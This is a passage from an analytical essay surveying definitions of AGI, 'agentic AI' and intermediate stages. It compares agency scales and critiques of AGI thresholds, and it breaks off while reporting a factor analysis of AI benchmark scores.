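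Kriuk acknowledges that no system with zero settings exists and that the index is crude. Developers could improve their scores by fixing choices during training, where the index doesn't count them. The count is also ambiguous for language models, because Kriuk treats the choice of a prompt template as a setting, but a 500-word prompt could count as one choice or hundreds.

Like Chollet's definition of intelligence, Kriuk's idea rewards systems that adapt to new tasks, but Kriuk subtracts credit for human tuning, while Chollet divides by prior knowledge and experience. The idea has little to do with agency. A program that learned to classify any hospital's X-rays without human tuning could get full marks even if it never took an action, while an agent that passed the Modern Turing Test could score badly because engineers had spent months tuning it for online retail.

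### Different boundaries

Two other proposals define middle stages in more detail. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses the grid of Morris and colleagues and proposes "specialized generalist" systems as a route from Emerging to Expert AGI. It argues that middling performance has limited practical value. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds. Its first agentic level requires, among other things, at least three tools and a 60% success rate when conditions change slightly. The next level requires measurable self-improvement for seven days in a row in at least one domain. The level called "Baby AGI" extends this to several domains and includes a requirement covering 30 days or more. These thresholds are easier to check than "minimal oversight", but choosing 60% or seven days is equally a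 matter of judgement.

| Middle stage | Main requirement for entering it | What comes after it | Must the system act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial capable intelligence | Achieves complex goals with minimal oversight | AGI or runaway superintelligence, depending on the passage | Yes |
| OpenAI's level 3 | Takes actions for a user over several days | AI that aids invention | Yes |
| Artificial adaptive intelligence | Handles varied tasks without human tuning | Systems that form their own goals | No |
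| "Baby AGI" | Improves in several domains and masters a new family of tools | "Full AGI" | Yes |

These boundaries measure different things, so there is no reason to expect systems to cross them in a fixed order, or to treat the stages as different names for the same point on a single path. The proposals also differ on whether the next step is desirable. In Kriuk's scheme, AI becomes general when it forms its own goals, an ability Suleyman wants developers to leave out.

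## Agents as a matter of degree

Artificial capable intelligence, OpenAI's level 3 and "Baby AGI" all require a system to act, so each definition needs a way to tell agents from other software. Computer scientists have looked for one since the 1990s. Many of them now treat agency as a set of properties that a system can have to different degrees, with no natural point at which a program becomes an agent.

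### Why a thermostat can count as an agent

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, so they described a weak sense of the word that most researchers could accept. In this sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
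- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds promptly to changes.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

AI researchers often used a stronger sense of "agent", in which people also describe or build the system in terms of mental states such as belief and intention. But people can describe almost anything in these terms, which weakens the distinction. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. The description fits everything the switch does, and sounds absurd only because there is a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that a system is an agent if its simplest consistent description uses mental terms. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on how well the observer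 understands its mechanism.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about ten definitions and suspected that each came from the examples its author had in mind. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

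Franklin and Graesser's own definition is stricter. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output normally has no effect on its next input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone restarts it. But a thermostat meets it, because it senses the temperature and switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it senses later.

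They accepted that their definition counted thermostats and bacteria as agents. They expected any definition of a real-world concept to fail in some borderline cases, and meant theirs to cover the broadest class, to which researchers could add requirements for particular purposes. Adding "must plan" would exclude the thermostat, but researchers would then have to decide how much planning is enough. Later researchers responded by grading the properties instead.

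### Grading the properties

Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, define four characteristics of increasing agency, all of which come in degrees. Underspecification is how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if it had a particular measurable objective, and long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time. A thermostat has a very direct impact but does no planning. An agent that books couriers does some planning, and its impact becomes more direct if its bookings no longer need a person's approval.

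*The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics to explain which risks are new. Chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, such as by deploying malicious code a chatbot wrote, but an agent can hack a website itself.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade only autonomy, which they define as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and computer the same at each level.

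| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research but asks the user which areas to explore |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles such as a login screen, or for sign-off on important actions |
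| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read the logs or switch it off |

(The roles here belong to the user. In Levels of AGI they belong to the AI, so "consultant" has the opposite meaning.)

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency depends partly on the tools available. An agent that processes figures all day without supervision, but can only use a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

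Their proposed test fits this distinction poorly because it measures how much help a system needs, which depends on capability as well as design. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and assigns level 5 if it reaches a set score. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent succeeds. A weak agent designed never to ask for help would fail the first round and receive a low level, although its design leaves the user almost no role.

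In *Defining AI Agents*, Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent use "agenticness" to mean the degree to which a system has the characteristics people associate with agents. They divide it into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency in memory, context and intent). They collect existing measures for each dimension but do not combine them into a single score. One measure of tool use gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that chose well seven times out of ten, misused a tool once and overlooked a better one twice would score 0.5.

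The schemes only partly overlap. For example, Lassiter and Bent treat learning as a separate dimension, while Chan and colleagues don't include it among their four characteristics. A system that never learns could therefore be highly agentic under Chan and colleagues' scheme but have a serious gap under Lassiter and Bent's.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions

The companies that sell agents use shorter definitions. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This definition concerns how much the user has to do. Anthropic's definition separates agents from workflows and requires that a language model direct the steps.

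A system can be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, or the reverse. A fixed script that books a courier every Friday, unsupervised, accomplishes a task independently, but no model directs it. A coding agent that must ask permission before running each command directs its own process, but whether it works "independently" is doubtful. A self-driving car that uses no language model could satisfy OpenAI's wording but would fail Anthropic's.

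OpenAI's definition has changed too. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists a 2023 version that required actions to contribute consistently to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. This version would exclude the courier script, but it also depends on two words of degree, "consistently" and "extended".

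### Profiles of a chess engine, a coding agent and a self-driving car

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found four properties running through the definitions they reviewed, though not every definition mentions generality explicitly. They grade each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy runs from complete dependence on a person to performing every task without oversight.
- Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in. Small effects in the physical world rate the same as moderate effects that pass through people, and higher than small effects in a simulation.
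- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals.
- Generality runs from no ability in any domain to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

They publish profiles for several systems, including AlphaGo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (a 2024 system) and Waymo's self-driving car. AlphaGo plays Go, but it can stand in for a chess engine because the two share the relevant features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools can stand in for a coding agent.

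| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (as AlphaGo) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding agent (as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Self-driving car (Waymo) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The chess engine chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games. It affects only a simulated board, and has one goal and one skill. The coding agent carries out long sequences of actions and works in several domains. The car has direct physical effects and balances safety, speed and comfort, but all its tasks involve driving.

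The chess engine leads on nothing, so it comes last. There is no such answer for the other two. The car has more autonomy and efficacy, the coding agent has more generality, and they tie on goal complexity. Adding up the scores gives the car 14 and the coding agent 13, but this assumes that all four properties matter equally. If generality counts *w* times as much as each of the others, the totals are

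car: 12 + 2*w*  coding agent: 10 + 3*w*

and the coding agent moves ahead once *w* is greater than 2. The sum also assumes that a step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size on every scale, which is hard to justify for levels that consist of verbal descriptions.

Some of the scores are also debatable. AlphaGo chooses its moves without human input, so someone could reasonably give it 4 for autonomy, the level for systems that do everything themselves in certain circumstances. The chess engine, scored the same way, would then score higher than the coding agent on autonomy and no longer rank clearly below it.

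More seriously, the efficacy scale has no category for direct action in real digital systems. Its environments are simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning the system affects the world only through people. A coding agent that deletes a company's customer records fits none of these, and neither does one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples, an AI that executes market trades worth millions of dollars. Suleyman had this kind of digital action in mind when he argued that most economic output passes through screens.

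An index can force systems into a single ranking. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* combines ten measures into one by taking their weighted geometric mean. Somebody has to choose the weights and the performance that counts as 0 and as 1 on each measure. Its autonomy score, for example, counts the actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap that depends on the type of work. Different choices could put the same systems in a different order.

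### What would make something an agent

Two groups, both mainly at Google DeepMind, have looked for a more basic account of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

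They demonstrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it heads left. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse switches direction, its choice depends on the consequences. The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, in which case it should head left to reach cheese on the right. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

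A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most reinforcement learning systems. Training adapts to consequences, but the finished system usually doesn't, because its behaviour no longer changes.

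They don't apply the test to language-model agents, which seem to pass more easily than other trained systems. The model's parameters are fixed, but the harness can give it a plain-language description of how a tool has changed. If a booking tool's description included a warning that each new booking cancelled the previous one, a competent model would stop making second bookings. The test could also measure degrees of agency by counting how many kinds of change a system can adapt to.

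Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no such test can give an answer that doesn't depend on the observer. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each requires a choice that the system doesn't determine.

1. An agent has a boundary. A person using a stick can be an agent with or without the stick, and an observer can draw the line around a learning program in several places.
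2. It is the source of its own actions. Whether it qualifies can depend on which causes the observer includes in the model.
3. It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs some principle for dismissing goals like these.
4. It adapts. A program that follows a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense, but the rule itself never changes.

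For the second condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. If a model of the courier agent included on-time delivery but not the client's satisfaction, their method could label delivery as the goal when it was only a means.

The argument is persuasive about thermostats but weaker against clear cases. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is purely philosophical and that they have no formal proof. They claim only that two plausible choices of variables disagree about the source of actions in some cases. All the plausible choices could still agree that a coding agent is an agent and a rock is not. A measurement that depends on a frame can also still be useful. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but police can issue speeding tickets because everyone measures it relative to the road. Abel and colleagues leave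 open how to choose a frame for agency, but they mention one candidate from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to call something an agent when that helps explain or predict what it does.

### Lines drawn for a purpose

Even if agency is a matter of degree, people can draw a boundary, but they need a reason for where they put it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as proof that graded scales can support regulation. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for agents, with stricter controls at higher levels.

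Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate the certificate. They also describe a case in which a line between levels would mislead. An agent that earns money by itself might look more dangerous than one that needs a person's approval, but the risks are similar if the second agent can earn the same money after a single click.

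The right place to draw a line depends on who needs it. A bank that wants to prevent unauthorised payments should care about any system that can spend money without approval, including a simple script. An employer deciding what to delegate would care more about planning and generality. Artificial capable intelligence is similarly defensible as a line for people who want to know when AI will have large economic effects. The $1 million figure is then a convenient choice, and a system need not change internally when it reaches that amount.

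### Whether the properties cluster

A defender of a natural middle stage can accept that every property is gradual and still reject this conclusion. Body weight, leg length and skull shape all vary continuously, yet cats and horses form two separate groups because no animals have the combinations in between. AI systems might also form separate groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that adding memory, reasoning or tools can raise several properties of an agent, sometimes sharply. If most developers add all three at once, few systems would remain in the middle, and the gap would be a good place for a boundary.

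Their published profiles are too few to test this, but they show no obvious gap. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one level higher on the first three and the same on generality. Feng and colleagues also give a reason to expect systems in between, which is that developers can raise or lower autonomy without changing anything else.

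Scoring a few hundred systems separately on each property would give better evidence. The sample would need to include ordinary chatbots, fixed workflows and game-playing programs as well as products that companies call agents. A sample of only simple chatbots and the most advanced agents would create an artificial gap by leaving out the systems in between. *The AI Agent Index* could supply some of the cases, but because it is a catalogue of agents, researchers would need to add other systems for comparison.

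Agentic systems would form a distinct cluster only if few systems had middling profiles. A strong correlation between the properties wouldn't be enough, because systems with more autonomy might also have more efficacy and more complex goals, yet still vary continuously from the weakest to the strongest. Researchers could check whether real systems fall into a few separate groups among the 1,296 profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales allow. They could also fit one statistical model with distinct groups and another with a continuous spread, and see which better predicts the scores of systems not used to fit them.

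The groups would also have to remain after reasonable changes to the scoring and the release of new products. A gap in one year's sample might only reflect what companies had chosen to sell. The groups would be more convincing if membership predicted something the scores didn't already include, such as how often a system caused an accident or replaced a contractor.

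## The case against naming a threshold at all

If people set every threshold according to their own needs, perhaps nobody should set one for AGI. Some critics think that pursuing AGI distorts research, or that nothing important happens when a system reaches the threshold. Others think that general intelligence doesn't exist, or that the term means nothing until someone specifies the tasks.

### AGI as a goal for research

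*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that keep a field from choosing good goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Bad science: vague concepts make claims hard to refute. One group took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
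- Presumed neutrality: researchers present choices about values as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example.
- Goal lottery: luck or incentives decide which goals a field adopts. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable computer chips had become widely available.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. "Generality" itself has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including a wide range of tasks, varied data and success on unseen problems.
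- Exclusion: affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say in the field's goals.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. If the field must have a single overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would drop AGI as a goal rather than try to improve its definition. They think people often want AGI as a goal because it gives the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the word carries too much hype for careful definitions to help. They concede, however, that Morris and colleagues have arguably avoided some of the traps, and that other efforts might also succeed.

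The paper makes a good case for specific goals. It is less clear how much would improve if researchers stopped using the term "AGI", because competition and money would still encourage exaggerated claims and a narrow range of research. "Benefiting human beings" is also at least as open to dispute as "AGI", and harder to test.

### Capability without immediate effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They think AI's economic effects will take decades, because companies must first develop products, train workers and reorganise. They conclude that an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

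Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. Definitions based on impact describe the state of the world, not a property of the system. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't outperform medical researchers if society doesn't let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are hard to test, and definitions based on benchmarks reward developers for beating the benchmark.

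Narayanan and Kapoor also accuse people who worry about AGI of confusing capability with power. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes proving theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which depend on what people allow the system to do as well. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep withholding that power however capable AI becomes, and that businesses will have good reasons to do so.

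The argument from slow adoption is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI research, where a company can use a new model as soon as it has trained one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI might accelerate its own development and recommend watching for this, but note that a system could meet a definition of AGI without causing such acceleration. This is a reason to choose a better milestone rather than abandon milestones. They also go too far in saying that a declaration of AGI has no implications, since people can attach consequences to the word, as Microsoft and OpenAI once did in a contract.

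### Doubts about general intelligence itself

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. *Transmission versus truth*, the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of one of her lectures, applies this argument to the stages of life. Children explore, adults gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. Each stage needs motives and ways of thinking that are in tension with those of the others.

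In a post quoted by 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed escaped from burning materials. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan disputes the usual evidence for general intelligence, the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He told Scientific American that such tests reflect the culture of their time. Many teenagers now pass calculus, which was beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

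Melanie Mitchell's published doubts are more cautious. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), she reports that AI researchers dispute whether AGI "means anything coherent at all". In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says that cognitive scientists understand intelligence as much more than solving tasks. There she is objecting that AI companies define intelligence too narrowly, and someone could agree while still believing in general intelligence.

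The trade-offs Gopnik describes are good evidence against a single faculty that does everything, but most definitions of AGI don't require one. Morris and colleagues ask for competence at most cognitive tasks, which a system could achieve with several specialised parts. A machine might also avoid some human trade-offs by running one copy that explores and another that plans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* keeps "general intelligence" as a name for the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, but argues that reducing this ability to one number requires arbitrary choices. The objection is therefore strongest against single scores, such as Legg and Hutter's Υ or Hendrycks and colleagues' total across ten abilities.

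### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is often considered the best human chess player ever. Programs that are fairly easy to write can beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

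Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, as well as learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialists to perform best, so they would use separate systems for predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

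Some arguments against naming a threshold rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning or search algorithm is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. But this average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern. The problems people care about share a great deal, including language, arithmetic and the behaviour of physical objects. One system can do well on all of them and do worse only on problems nobody needs to solve.

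Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next. They acknowledge elsewhere that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when the tasks compete for the model's capacity.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Neither standard is much use for judging AI. Hassabis's would also count an ordinary laptop as general, because it could run any learning program if it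 had unlimited time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues count problems that people can't handle, but most of those problems interest no one.

SAI is also more general than its name suggests, because the system must be able to learn every human task. Morris and colleagues' Competent level requires only median skill at most cognitive tasks, although a system must already have that skill. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful", and the measured speed of learning would depend on which tasks an examiner chose. Their proposal keeps a threshold but measures learning instead of skill.

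### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove that the statement "this system is AGI" is incomplete. The speaker also has to specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar's definition has nine conditions, including autonomy and the ability to benefit from tools. The simplest is breadth:

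P_{τ∼μ}(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here A is the system and B is its budget of time, memory and other resources. The task τ is drawn at random from μ, a probability distribution over tasks. Π is the system's performance, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the highest failure rate allowed. If δ is 0.05, the system must have at least a 95% chance of passing a task drawn from μ.

Majumdar first shows that the verdict depends on which tasks μ contains. A system can pass if μ contains only tasks it does well and fail if it contains only tasks it does badly. This result is correct and resembles Leike and Hutter's finding that a different reference machine can reverse a ranking.

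The second result is that a small change in μ can reverse the verdict. The proof mixes in a task that the system fails. Majumdar describes the necessary change as "arbitrarily small", but the theorem covers only changes larger than δ. Suppose that a system fails 1% of the time and the definition tolerates 5%. If an examiner replaces a share η of the distribution with a task that the system always fails, its failure rate becomes

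0.01(1 − η) + η,

which exceeds 5% only if η is more than about 4%. A system that already fails exactly 5% of the time could lose its status after a tiny change, but any pass mark has borderline cases. Majumdar also offers a theorem against universal robustness, but one step of its proof is valid only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

The third result is that no general procedure can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If there are finitely many tasks and each run has a time limit, an examiner could in principle run the agent on every task and count the failures.

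Majumdar also requires certification to be exact and correct for every agent. That may be impossible with infinitely many tasks, but an examiner can still test a sample. In 300 random tasks, a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about three, and one with a 10% failure rate about 30, so the examiner would rarely confuse them. Similarly, engineers routinely test software even though Rice's theorem rules out a perfect detector for every kind of bug.

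Majumdar concludes that an AI can't base its self-improvement on certifying its own generality. This doesn't rule out the more practical method of comparing two versions on the same test and keeping the better one.

The dependence on μ matters most in practice. Brockman's "I think we're there" is fairly open to this criticism because he named no set of tasks. GDPval specifies its occupations, tasks and scoring, so the criticism doesn't undermine it, although a high score shows competence only at that kind of work.

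### Who sets the threshold

Whoever chooses the tasks has some control over whether a system qualifies as general AI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count as the achievement: performance on tasks, replacement of workers, a place on a scale of capability, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency in learning. A sixth position is to refuse to set a threshold.

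Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that AI has become AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Given the evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance could support that claim. The claim resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but their definition requires AI to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities.

The paper also raises the questions of who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, and who can check or change it. A company that is raising money benefits if people think AGI has arrived, while one that wants to avoid regulation benefits if they think it is far off, and a company can be in both positions at once.

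Countries that import AI usually have little influence over these definitions. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of global investment in AI. Aguilera Briones wants such countries to develop the expertise to challenge thresholds others have written. Aguilera Briones rated the definitions alone, and acknowledges that independent raters might disagree and that the author would benefit professionally if the proposal were adopted.

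More evidence about machines may not end the dispute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described some terms in politics, art and morality as "essentially contested concepts". Competent people keep disagreeing about what they mean because the terms express approval as well as describe. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" at least partly fits this account. But a contested concept can still be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the view that disagreement over "privacy" is desirable because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

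### Vague words that still work

The law often turns vague concepts into definite rules. People become adults gradually, but courts and election officials need a rule, so legislatures choose an age, such as eighteen.

This comparison supports thresholds in general better than it supports AGI as a threshold. Legislatures can set a legal age and anyone can check a birth certificate, but no institution has comparable authority to define AGI, and no test for it is as simple. Many countries also set different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol, which suggests using several thresholds for AI, each for its own purpose. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI, but a law needs only one definition that suits its purpose.

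The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a destination that is clear from far away but becomes vague as you get close. A driver in Scotland can easily head for London, although people in its outer suburbs may disagree about whether they live in London. If AGI is like this, the present disagreement about what counts as AGI may be a sign that it is close, and doesn't show that the goal was meaningless.

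In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses a similar image to argue for giving up the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when every AI system was far outside the cloud, because it pointed in a rough direction. The best systems are now inside it, so they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Toner recommends naming specific milestones instead, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

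Irving's comparison and Toner's advice are compatible. A city's name helps a driver choose a motorway but not find a particular house. Toner's milestones are better for forecasts and policy, though they are also somewhat vague, since someone would have to decide how much human help research could involve and still count as "fully automated".

A less charitable explanation for the disagreement is that people keep making definitions stricter. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redraw the boundary of "real intelligence" whenever machines reach it. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but definitions have also become easier to meet. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus complains that definitions based on benchmarks have dropped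 the generality that was central to the original idea.

### The same objections to ACI and agentic AI

Changing the name removes some of these problems but not others.

| Objection to AGI | Artificial capable intelligence | "Agentic AI" |
|---|---|---|
| People use one term for different things | Applies less, because one person coined it, though his descriptions vary | Applies fully |
| The definition hides choices about values | Applies less, because the focus on practical effects is open | Applies to rankings, which need weights |
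| Effects depend on slow adoption | Applies in part | Applies only to forecasts of its impact |
| General intelligence doesn't exist | Mostly misses, because ACI need not be fully general | Misses, because a narrow system can be an agent |
| The verdict depends on the chosen tasks | Applies fully | Applies to test scores, but less to definitions based on design |
| Interested parties set the threshold | Applies, because Suleyman ran an AI company | Applies, because companies label their own products |

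"Agentic" avoids several of the objections because it can describe how a system works without claiming that the system is intelligent or important. Under Anthropic's definition, an engineer can check whether a model or a fixed script directs the steps, which doesn't require choosing a distribution of tasks. But once someone says that a system is agentic enough to replace an employee, the choice of tasks matters as much as it does for AGI.

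Slow adoption is a weaker objection to ACI than to AGI. A system that can run an online shop can have some effect before a whole industry retrains its staff. But it still needs a bank, suppliers and a marketplace that will deal with it, and any of them could refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would count this access as power rather than capability, and Suleyman's definition of ACI doesn't separate the two.

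## Do agentic tests measure a separate ability?

"Agentic" can describe how a system is built, but it could also name an ability that models have to different degrees. If it does, some models should do consistently better across agentic tests than their results on exams and coding puzzles suggest, and others consistently worse. Researchers can look for this pattern with statistical methods that psychologists developed to study people.

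### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, contributes to performance on all of them. Factor analysis formalizes this idea by treating each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors that many tests share, plus a part specific to that test. The weights are called loadings. Psychologists used this method to build the theory of ten or more broad human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted for AI.

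Suppose that a group of models takes two exams and two agentic tests, and that all four tests have a loading of 0.8 on one general factor. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose that the two agentic tests actually correlate at 0.84. The general factor leaves 0.20 of this unexplained. A second factor that only the agentic tests share, with a loading of about 0.45 on each, would account for the difference, since 0.45² is about 0.20. Each agentic score would then be

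0.8 × general ability + 0.45 × agentic ability + a part specific to the test.

A separate agentic ability should produce this kind of surplus correlation. If the agentic tests correlated at only 0.64, they would show no sign of a separate ability.

Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The main difference, as Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, is that components absorb all the variance in the scores, including what is peculiar to one test, while factors cover only the variance that tests share. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. With either method, researchers need a rule for deciding how many factors are real. A common one, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all of those found in same-sized tables of random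 numbers.

Both methods can detect only differences between the systems in the sample. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival way of profiling AI systems, points out that an ability produces no factor if nearly all the models have it or nearly all lack it. If no model in a sample could run a business for a month, that ability would not show up in the results, even if it were distinct from the others.

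### Epoch's general component and the Claude component

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the rest.

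The second component was only borderline significant under parallel analysis. These tests had the largest weights on it:

| Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves very hard mathematics problems | −0.26 |
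| VPCT | Predicts physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

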